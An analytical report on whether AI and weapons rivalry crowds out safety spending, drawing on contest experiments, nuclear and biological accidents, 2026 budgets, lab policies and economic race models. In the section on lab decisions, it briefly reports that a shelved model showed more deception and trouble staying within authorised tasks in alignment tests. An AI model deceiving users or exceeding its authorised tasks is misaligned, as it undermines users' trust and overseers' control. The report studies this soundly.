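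People who met a new opponent in each of ten rounds spent 63% of their endowment on average. They began at 52% and reached 72% by the last round, although spending more than half couldn't be profitable, whatever they believed their opponent would spend. Spending rose because players with a worse chance of winning than their opponent spent more in the next round, while those with a better chance didn't cut back. A player whose chance was 20 percentage points below the opponent's raised their spending by roughly 6% of the endowment, other things being equal.

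People who kept the same opponent for ten rounds spent only 38% on conflict, but this average combines two different groups. Of the 38 pairs, 25 never had a peaceful round and spent 55%. The other 13 were at peace for most of the ten rounds and spent about 7%. Five of these pairs were peaceful from the start. In the other eight, peace began only after a round in which one player had spent nothing on conflict and so had risked losing everything. Peace was far more likely if the winner of that round took less than usual.

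Lacomba and colleagues also tested how much a winner-takes-all prize matters. When a lottery winner got all of the loser's income, people spent 69% on conflict. When they instead divided the income in proportion to their spending, as in Durham and colleagues' design, they spent 58%. For someone who cares only about average earnings, a small increase in spending brings the same return in both versions, so the difference must come from how people feel about winning and losing. If leaders react the same way, the belief that whoever wins AI wins everything could increase spending by more than the models predict.

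Duffy and Kim tested what happens when someone can impose a common level of defence. In groups of ten, each person chose every round whether to produce goods or steal them, and producers also chose how much of their time to spend on defence. In equilibrium, about 77% of people steal and producers spend about 77% of their time on defence. Groups came close to this, though producers often defended themselves too little. In other sessions, an eleventh participant set the level of defence for all producers, and nearly all the stealing stopped. Producers still spent much of their time on defence, so the common rule reduced the waste from conflict but did not bring disarmament.

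### Why people overspend

Other experiments test the fixed-prize model. In 1989, Millner and Pratt had pairs of participants bid for $8, with each person's chance of winning equal to their share of the total bids. Decisiveness (*m*) is 1 in this setup, so the fixed-prize formula gives a bid of $2, but people bid significantly more. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 studies of this kind and found significant overspending in 28. The median excess was 72%, and the excess in those 28 ranged from 10% to 256%. In some of them, participants lost money on average.

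The median is probably too high an estimate for two rivals, because overspending increased with the number of contestants and with the size of their budgets relative to the prize. Based on Sheremeta's estimates, two people whose budgets equal the prize would overspend by about 22%. In one of the studies reviewed, Lim and colleagues found overspending of 30% with two contestants, 61% with four and 230% with nine.

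Part of the overbidding comes from mistakes. In one of Sheremeta's own experiments, four people competed for 120 units, and the equilibrium bid was 22.5. People with a budget of 60 bid 29.3 on average, while those with a budget of 40 bid 21.0. Random bids would have averaged 30 and 20, so both groups bid much as confused people would. But the larger budget also made people richer, which may have made them more willing to spend.

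Many people also enjoy winning for its own sake. When Sheremeta offered a prize worth nothing, more than 40% of participants paid for a chance to win it. These participants also tended to bid more than others when the prize had value, although the correlation was modest (0.31).

In a later review, Sheremeta concludes that laboratory results support most of the models' predictions about how behaviour changes when the contest changes, even though people spend too much overall. One such prediction is the discouragement effect, in which a competitor who is far behind makes less effort.

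### Safe and Unsafe choices in an AI race

Participants in these contests could waste money, but they couldn't cause an accident by being careless. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, added that risk. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. Their average age was in the late twenties, and 44% of those analysed were South African. Each received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5.

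Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and a tie split the prize.

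Only winners, including players who tied, could suffer a setback, in which case they lost everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to how often they had chosen Unsafe. For a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table shows expected earnings in a nine-round race, the average length under these rules, alongside what participants did.

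| Maximum risk of a setback | Both players always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe move against a player who is always Safe | Share of Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

A single Unsafe move was enough to break a tie, and it raised a player's expected earnings by more than two thirds even when the maximum risk was 90%. When the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, the race was a dilemma, because both players would have earned much more if both had been careful. When it was 10%, two reckless players could expect to earn slightly more than two careful ones, so the race was not a dilemma.

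Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. They later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the other two groups.

Attitudes to risk made little difference either. Before the race, participants chose one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to either 2 or 70. People who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race and, if anything, were slightly less likely to, according to the estimates.

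The opponent's last move was a better predictor. In one analysis, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, enough to raise a 45% chance to 66%. The effect was weaker in the analysis planned in advance, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs. After a round in which the participant had chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds by only about a third, and the estimate was not quite statistically significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.057). Some of what looks like retaliation may therefore reflect other things the two players had in common, such as how their race had gone so far.

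The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another that left out participants' first moves (*p* = 0.113). After choosing Unsafe, participants were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. These patterns were found only after the original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. The study offers only weak support for the theory that capable competitors take more risks when they fall behind.

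To explain the behaviour, the researchers simulated a population in which people tend to adopt strategies that earn more. When this tendency is strong, the dominant strategy depends on the level of risk. At 10% risk, players always choose Unsafe. At 60%, they start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% they start with Safe and then copy. But the simulation fitted the data best when the tendency was weak and people often changed strategy at random. It therefore shows that copying an opponent can be a successful strategy, but not that most participants used it.

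The experiment doesn't directly test whether an external threat crowds out safety, because everyone had a rival and the competition was equally intense in all three groups. The unsafe option also paid more in every round, so some people might have chosen it even without a rival. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, so there was no shared hazard. A direct test would have some people work towards a fixed goal alone and others race a rival to it, with accidents that harmed everyone. Comparing the two groups would show how much the rivalry reduced caution.

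### Small stakes and real governments

Some of these results may apply less well to governments than others. Confusion explains part of the overspending in contests, and a government may be less confused because it has analysts and months to think. But experience doesn't always help, since people who met new opponents in the experiment by Lacomba and colleagues moved further from equilibrium as they played more rounds.

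Experiments with a £2 prize may also overstate how much the pleasure of winning matters. That pleasure would be a small part of a decision about national survival, although leaders who value prestige and spend taxpayers' money might still pay heavily for it. The experiments probably understate the fear of disaster. Participants risk losing a few pounds rather than killing millions of people, so they may be more reckless than ministers would be.

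Governments also make decisions through organisations, where an official responsible for safety can object, delay a test or leak a document, while a participant in an experiment answers to nobody. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which way people react than of how much safety a state would give up. The result most likely to apply to states is that people put more into fighting and less into production when fighting brings greater rewards, because it appeared in experiments and follows from ordinary self-interest.

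### Dangerous weapons under rivalry

At meetings of physicists in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller raised the fear that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His calculations turned out to be flawed, but Stafford and colleagues report that the physicists kept worrying about a catastrophe until the first atomic test, Trinity, in July 1945.

Manhattan Project scientists repeatedly calculated this risk. The work needed only a few theorists and didn't delay the bomb, so it sacrificed little performance. Rivalry is more likely to have affected how much remaining doubt they would accept. Stafford and colleagues attribute the decision to go ahead partly to fear of a German bomb. That fear explains why the project began and why it hurried, but the German threat had ended with Germany's surrender ten weeks before the test. The United States was still fighting Japan, which was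 far from having a bomb.

The fire at Windscale in north-west England in October 1957 is better evidence that pressure to produce weapons can reduce safety margins. Britain had built two reactors there to make plutonium for atomic bombs, and later also used them to make tritium for a hydrogen bomb, which their designers hadn't planned for. To increase output, engineers reduced the aluminium around material in the reactors, which left less protection against overheating. One reactor caught fire while operators were heating it to release energy stored in its graphite, and radioactive material spread across the countryside.

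Britain would hardly have wanted a hydrogen bomb without a Soviet threat, but the immediate reasons for the hurry were diplomatic. Harold Macmillan's government wanted to test the bomb before an international ban could prevent it, and hoped that success would persuade the United States to share nuclear secrets again. After the fire, Macmillan withheld the full report of the official inquiry, partly because it might have made the Americans less willing to share.

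Windscale also had a precaution that stayed in place despite the pressure. While the reactors were under construction, the physicist John Cockcroft insisted on fitting filters at the top of their chimneys. The change was late and expensive, and the filters became known as "Cockcroft's Folly". During the fire, they caught much of the radioactive dust.

The link to rivalry is weaker in the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak. Stafford and colleagues note that pathogens escaped from Soviet biological weapons laboratories several times. The Sverdlovsk leak, the best-known case, happened in April 1979 (Emery-Xu and colleagues misdate it to 1982) and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged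 filter and the next shift had started production without replacing it.

Rivalry helps explain why the laboratory existed, although the United States had renounced biological weapons ten years earlier. It doesn't explain the missing filter. Alibek's account describes a failure to pass on a message, which could happen in any factory, rather than a decision to save time or money to beat the Americans.

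The clearest evidence that a government knowingly gave up safety because of a rival involves command over nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use them if the Soviet Union invaded, in case communications with Washington failed. According to Stafford and colleagues, he knew the risk that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a nuclear war. Because he kept the decision secret, it couldn't have deterred an invasion, and Stafford and colleagues infer that he wanted only to improve the chances of winning a war. The decision traded safety for performance, but it didn't move money from safety to weapons.

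His successor, President Kennedy, moved in the opposite direction. In June 1962, he ordered the installation of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code, on American weapons in Europe. Rivalry with the Soviet Union was strong at the time, and the Cuban missile crisis came four months later. But the main worry was that allied troops or American officers might use the weapons without permission. Locks could also delay a response to an attack, and the US Navy kept them off its submarine missiles for the rest of the Cold War.

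In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar controls. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities, so safer Soviet weapons were in America's interest. The speech explained the purpose of the locks without revealing how to build or defeat them. It is hard to tell whether the speech changed Soviet practice, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep tight control over their officers. Still, the case shows that a state in an intense rivalry can add a safety measure and encourage its enemy to copy it.

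### Accidents are easier to find than precautions

These cases are a poor sample because they are among the most famous in the history of dangerous technology. A fire leaves victims, an inquiry and books, but when an engineer prevents one by refusing to shorten an inspection, the only record may be a memo in a closed archive. Cockcroft's filters are well known because the accident happened, and without it they might be remembered as a waste of money.

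Suppose that 40 weapons programmes handled dangerous technology, 20 of them under intense rivalry, and that five in each group of 20 had a serious accident. Rivalry would have made no difference to the accident rate. But a historian who looked only at accidents under intense rivalry would find five, each with a worried government and a tight schedule. To discover that rivalry didn't matter, the historian would also need the 15 rivalrous programmes without accidents and the 20 programmes with less rivalry. Hardly any real weapons programmes lacked a rival, so the most useful comparison is rarely possible.

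Secrecy biases the record in the other direction. The Soviet Union hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk deaths for 13 years, and the full Windscale report stayed secret for three decades. Other accidents may never have come to light, especially in countries whose archives remain closed. Counting the famous cases therefore won't measure the damage done by rivalry, but we can't assume that they exaggerate it.

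Records from within a single programme would be more informative. If a weapons laboratory carried out monthly inspections, for instance, researchers could check whether it postponed more of them after news of a rival's progress, even if no accident followed. They could also check whether safety staffing and funding changed. The cases here contain no such figures, so they can't show whether safety investment fell, either in amount or as a share of the total.

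## Safety spending and safety decisions under AI competition

Rivalry over AI has now lasted long enough to leave evidence in budgets, contracts, court rulings and cancelled products. At least five of the models' predictions can be tested against this evidence.

| Prediction | Where it comes from | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety's share falls as rivals draw level | The race between states with known capabilities | Loosely fits American federal spending; labs publish too little to check |
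| 2. Laggards near the frontier cut safety first | Stafford and colleagues' model of deploying or waiting | Thin and mixed evidence |
| 3. Safety work that also improves performance survives | The race with a lower performance cost of safety | Best supported, with an exception in military AI |
| 4. The amount can rise while the share falls | The worked example with a growing budget | Likely in the United States, if Congress passes pending bills |
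| 5. Rivals don't match one side's restraint | The prisoner's dilemma and Tan's model | Holds for military contracts; untested for delayed models |

Fudenberg and Koh's model is an exception to the fifth prediction, because its firms can match a rival's restraint.

### What governments spend

The main American office for testing advanced AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Biden administration set up as the AI Safety Institute. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). FedScoop reports that it received the same amount in each of the previous two years. A loan from another government fund brings this year's total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

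Few legislators seem to want CAISI to be this small. In June 2026, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said that was too little and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody could yet say how much CAISI needed. Transformer blames a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an enlarged CAISI would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

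The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $46 billion for AI infrastructure, much of it government-owned computing power, $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are classified, and $500 million for projects meant to speed up the department's use of AI. Together, these requests are about 4,900 times what Congress gave CAISI in 2026. The ratio is only a rough guide, since it compares a request with money already granted, and a data centre can run safety tests as well as weapons software. Still, the department lists "rigorous, realistic testing and evaluation" among the tasks to fund in its missile defence request, while its descriptions of the three AI items include nothing similar.

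Congress may not grant most of this money. The AI request depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority of the Senate pass a budget bill. Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* that Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said in November that Congress was out of time for that. He expected a defence budget closer to $1 trillion than to the $1.45 trillion requested. The Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion of the requested one-time money, including funds for munitions and missile defence, into its regular defence bill, according to its *Defense, 2027*. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December, and the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes the final levels as unsettled.

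If Congress approved everything, the fourth prediction would come true by a wide margin. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had $225.9 million in 2026 and would get $54.6 billion in 2027. CAISI's funding would double from $10 million to $20 million, but it would fall from $44 to 37 cents for every $1,000 the group received. Much of the group's money would go to logistics and defence against enemy drones, so the comparison exaggerates the growth of capability investment. Even if Congress cut the group's increase by nine tenths, CAISI's funding would still shrink relative to the group's.

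Rivalry is at least the official reason for the wider buildup. The Senate Appropriations Committee justified record spending by citing the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. This only loosely supports the first prediction, which concerns a rival that catches up. CAISI's budget stayed at $10 million for three years regardless of the gap with China.

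In October 2026, the British government announced another £120 million for its AI Security Institute (AISI). Even before this increase, AISI had almost six times the funding of America's CAISI and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. Relative to the size of each country's economy, AISI's funding was about 40 times CAISI's.

The money is part of a wider package set out in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Britain is not a leading contender to build the most advanced AI, but a disaster would still affect it. The models predict more safety spending from states in that position. The timing suggests a simpler cause, though, because the increase followed security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

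Safety spending in the European Union and China is harder to compare. The EU's AI Office both promotes and supervises the use of AI, so its total budget isn't a measure of safety spending. China's counterpart to the British and American institutes is a network of existing organisations with no single published budget.

Budgets also don't show changes in what a safety office is allowed to do. Between April and June 2026, CAISI lost influence but no funding. In April, the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models. Transformer reports that its staff kept testing models, but nobody in government or at the labs has to listen to them.

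### What labs disclose

AI companies spend far more than any safety office. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, 2026) put planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Most of that buys computing power, which can serve customers, train new models or run safety experiments, so the totals don't show how much goes to capability investment.

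Labs publish safety policies and test results, but they do not regularly report what share of their staff or computing power goes to safety. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because the claim that military rivalry crowds out safety investment is about that share. If a lab halved it, outsiders might notice only when researchers resigned.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. The team broke up in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, said on leaving that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". His complaint fits crowding out well, but safety was competing with commercial work, not military work.

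Some smaller sums are public. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, which funds outside research on keeping AI systems under control, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. With money from Microsoft and others, the project's funding passed £27 million. These gifts show that labs in a race still pay for some safety research that their rivals can use, but not how much the labs spend on safety internally.

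### Which safety work keeps its funding

The American and British governments both plan to spend heavily on security. The Pentagon's budget request includes $20.5 billion for cyber capabilities, according to MeriTalk. Alongside the money for AISI, the British package includes £130 million for two cyber defence programmes and £165 million for biosecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the biosecurity work with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits cost the companies less than their face value and may win them users.

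This fits the third prediction, because protecting against hackers and germs doesn't slow a country's AI developers. Officials have also changed their wording to stress security. Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025, and the House bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The Alignment Project attracted money even though its research has a less direct military or commercial use. So the British record shows that security work grew, but it does not show that other safety work shrank as a result.

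Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that military AI is doing the opposite of what the third prediction implies, which is that armed forces should insist on reliability under threat. They trace the accepted standards for dangerous technology to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. American institutions set such limits through public deliberation during a real arms race. Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers use talk of an arms race to set looser limits for themselves.

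*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicted that officials might come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. If a 10% risk were spread over ten years and losing control killed everyone, each person would face about a 1% chance of death a year, roughly 100 times Starr's upper limit.

Khlaaf and West also object to what AI developers call safety. In engineering, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a defined limit on harm in a particular use. They accuse labs and AI safety organisations of borrowing such terms for claims that nobody can verify. If they are right, spending labelled as safety could rise while the assurance that a military system works gets weaker. They argue from history and the language of policy, and don't compare test results or accident rates before and after the rivalry intensified. Still, their argument points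 to a weakness in the third prediction. Safety that improves performance survives competition only if buyers can tell that it does. They see at once that a system has arrived early, but may not learn that it is unreliable until it is used in combat.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on how the military may use its models is the best-documented case of a government punishing restraint. The Pentagon used two laws to designate the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to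 influence its models was itself a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

That reasoning could affect more than this contract. Developers need some ability to change a model after delivery so they can repair faults that testing missed. If they can lose government business for having that ability, they have a reason to give up control that might be useful in an emergency. The ruling doesn't require them to give it up, and a contract could allow repairs under military supervision.

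The Pentagon's agreements with eight companies show that other labs didn't join Anthropic in refusing its terms. This fits the fifth prediction, because competitors could take the work when one supplier refused the terms. It is weaker evidence about safety investment, because some of the eight may never have shared Anthropic's objections, in which case they gave up no restraint to compete.

The same government has also held its leading labs back. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026). These actions show that the government does not always put speed first, but fear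 of rivals may still have caused the delay, since export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners. CAISI's tests had little influence on the decision, which Transformer attributes to a struggle among the president's advisers.

### Decisions inside the labs

Two labs' safety policies now take competitors' behavior into account. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to make it only if doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced a 2023 promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. TIME reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk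 of catastrophe was significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made little sense to stop alone while competitors continued.

Anthropic's condition closely resembles the race models, in which a leader can be cautious but a state that is level with its rival can't. It is also the clearest case of a lab citing competition to justify weakening a commitment. However, neither policy is limited to foreign competitors, and both concern what a lab might do. A lab could weaken its promise without changing its practice, or weaken its practice while keeping the promise on paper.

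There is little evidence from labs' behavior to test the second prediction. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, when it was trying to catch up with OpenAI, and published its safety documentation weeks later. xAI, which was also trying to catch up, released Grok 4 that July without a safety report and published one in August. But OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a safety report that spring, saying the model wasn't at the frontier. A late report doesn't prove that a lab skipped tests, and three releases are too few to show that laggards behave worse.

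Among states, the laggard, China, does not seem to be gambling. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". This is consistent with Stafford and colleagues' model, in which a laggard that is too far behind waits. However, almost any Chinese behaviour could fit the model unless someone first estimates how far behind China is.

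The most important counterexample came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

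A lab in a close race therefore gave up a finished product because of safety tests, which rules out the strongest version of the crowding-out claim. It is less clear how much the lab gave up, because the model's successor arrived about a month after the planned release. Business customers also wouldn't want an AI agent that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions. Shelving such a model protects sales as well as the public, so the decision fits the third prediction at least as well as it contradicts the first. A harder test would be whether a lab shelves a model that customers like and only its safety team distrusts.

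The episode also doesn't show whether rivals match one lab's restraint. OpenAI didn't ask anyone else to wait, and competitors couldn't respond to the decision until they learned of it. Proposals for labs to limit their pace together came later.

### Two rivalries at once

Even a complete record of falling safety budgets wouldn't show that military rivalry caused the fall, because competition for customers grew over the same years as competition between the United States and China. When two possible causes rise together, researchers can't tell from the data how much each contributed, which economists call an identification problem.

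Commercial competition so far looks like a stronger influence on the labs than military rivalry. Each of the Pentagon agreements of 2025 was worth at most about 0.1% of what Alphabet planned to invest in 2026. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage warns that companies and countries have reason to cut corners on safety, and finds this already visible in the commercial sector. Military money could matter more in future, since the $46 billion request for AI infrastructure equals about 6% of the four technology companies' planned spending.

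A threat can also affect decisions that involve no spending, because people cite it to justify them. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Even if China posed no danger, a company would profit from faster approval and weaker foreign competitors, and officials who dislike regulation would have a reason to cite China. Their statements show that the threat is a persuasive argument, but not that policy would have been different without it.

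Factors other than military rivalry also affect safety spending and decisions. Transformer links the removal of CAISI's head partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which has more to do with domestic politics than with rivalry with China. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that federal research funding as a whole is set to fall in 2027, so a safety programme that loses money that year may be losing it along with the rest of science.

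With better data, researchers could separate some of these causes. When an American lab releases a strong model, its domestic competitors face more commercial pressure but no new foreign threat, while a Chinese release of similar quality increases both commercial pressure and the foreign threat. If labs shortened their testing by two weeks after American releases and by five weeks after Chinese ones, the extra three weeks would be a rough estimate of the effect of the foreign threat. Researchers would need the start and end dates of each lab's tests, which labs could publish without revealing anything about how their models work. Comparing labs with and without military contracts would help less, because labs choose whether to seek those contracts.

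### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Many people who worry about AI disasters still want the United States to race, at least for now. They think a country well ahead of its rivals can stop at the dangerous point, then study and fix its most advanced systems before anyone catches up, while a country that is only level with its rivals cannot. If they are right, investing in capabilities now would make it possible to invest in safety later, and a fall in the share of spending that goes to safety could be part of a sensible plan.

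In the race models, a state that knows it has a large lead chooses more safety, which supports part of this argument. But the models assign leads at random, while a real lab has to earn its lead, partly with resources it could have used for safety.

Suppose a lab with 100 safety researchers would reach a dangerous level of AI in three years, at the same time as its rival. By then it would have done 300 researcher-years of safety work. If it moves 50 of those researchers to capability, it reaches that level in two and a half years, having done 125. It then pauses for six months with all 100 back on safety, which adds 50, for a total of 175. To match the original 300, each year of research during the pause would have to be worth three and a half times as much as a year before it, or the lab would have to put 350 people on safety during the pause.

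Both conditions could hold. Researchers may learn much more from a system that is nearly dangerous than from its weaker predecessors, and by then AI could do much of the work. But the rival may speed up in response, and both sides would then reach the dangerous point earlier, with no lead. The lab might also fail to recognise when to stop, or find a six-month lead too profitable to give up.

The United States could be a year ahead of China while its best labs were only weeks apart. A lab that paused alone for six months would lose its place to an American competitor, so the national lead would allow time for a pause only if the leading labs stopped together. Anthropic's policy makes any delay conditional on its own position in the race, a condition that may rarely be met when the labs are so close.

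Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Brundage, defends speed for a different reason. She argues that the most dangerous period is the one before artificial general intelligence arrives, when states can't tell what their rivals have and may misjudge them, and that a faster and more transparent race would shorten it. The collection's editors point out that this depends on whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely. The American record of 2026 is discouraging on this point, because the government stopped publishing CAISI's assessments just as the models became more powerful.

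## What the models say would restore safety investment

In two papers from November 2026, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two ways to slow rivals down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* examines a speed limit on competing labs in one country, and *Agreements Have a Clock* examines a pause agreed between two countries. Both papers take their main inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan offers these figures as illustrations, not estimates, so the results are more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting risks.

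### The price of one month's delay

In the model, three equal labs each put 5% of their computing power into safety research and divide the rest between capability research and customers. A lab that does less capability research reaches each level of capability later and with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer at each level. At the racing pace, if every lab took one more month, the extra knowledge would lower the cumulative hazard by about 11 percentage points and the longer exposure would add back a little under 3. The net reduction, *V*, is 8.3 percentage points at that pace.

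If one lab alone delays by a month, its profits arrive later and lose *r* of their value, where *r* is the monthly discount rate of 0.25%. The delay also makes the lab less likely to win. The contest has the logistic form, with arrival dates in place of effort and a decisiveness (*m*) of 0.075 per month. When *N* equal labs compete, a month's delay lowers a lab's chance of winning by *m*(*N* − 1)/*N*², or 1.7 percentage points for three labs. If the winner gets a share *w* of the industry's future value and the labs split the rest equally, the prize is worth *Nw* times what each lab expects to earn. The lower chance of winning therefore costs the lab *m*(*N* − 1)*w*/*N* of its expected earnings, or 2.5% for three labs with *w* at one half.

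In return, the lab makes only its own system safer, which lowers the hazard by *V*/*N*. It accepts the delay if this reduction is at least as large as the two losses together. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the hurdle:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *m*(*N* − 1)*w*

For three labs, the right-hand side is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Discounting contributes 0.25 percentage points, the externality 0.5 and the contest 7.5. Under a common rule, all the labs wait together, so no lab's odds of winning change and the whole reduction in hazard counts as a benefit of waiting. The right-hand side then falls to *r*, or 0.25%.

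The next table shows where labs stop slowing down under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Hurdle per month | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but each lab counts only a third of it | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
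| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | – | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A research share of 0.06% is close to a ban. If politics allowed only a year's delay, most of the benefit would disappear.

How much of the gap between racing and the common rule is due to the contest depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. If the externality is removed first, removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the gap, or 20% if the full-speed risk is 25%. Even when the contest is removed first, its share falls as the assumed risk falls, to 35% at a full-speed risk of 15% and zero at about 12%, where impatience and the externality alone would make labs race at the assumed speed. Gan notes that median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, although the surveys didn't cover a full-speed takeoff specifically.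 In this model, anyone who thinks the danger of a takeoff is that low has little reason to blame the contest for the gap.

Increasing the number of labs from two to four raises the hurdle from 5.0% to 10.6% and the risk of catastrophe from 53% to 81%. These labs bring their own computing power, whereas the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model share a fixed pool.

### Remedies short of a common rule

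If one lab alone cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction from binding all three labs. By the model's formulas, the careful lab's chance of winning drops from one third to about 1%, so few boards would volunteer to do this.

Raising safety spending directly achieves slightly more. If a rule raised every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% without limiting speed, the risk would fall to 53.6%. The labs would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, a form of risk compensation that would offset part of the reduction. With a common rule on speed as well, the same safety share would reduce the risk to 4.1%.

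That response is probably exaggerated, because it leaves no computing power for customers. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs, so the labs lose nothing by abandoning customers. For the same reason, labs that could choose their own safety share would move computing power from customers to safety. Gan therefore fixes the safety share, so the model explains why labs hurry but not why their safety budgets are small.

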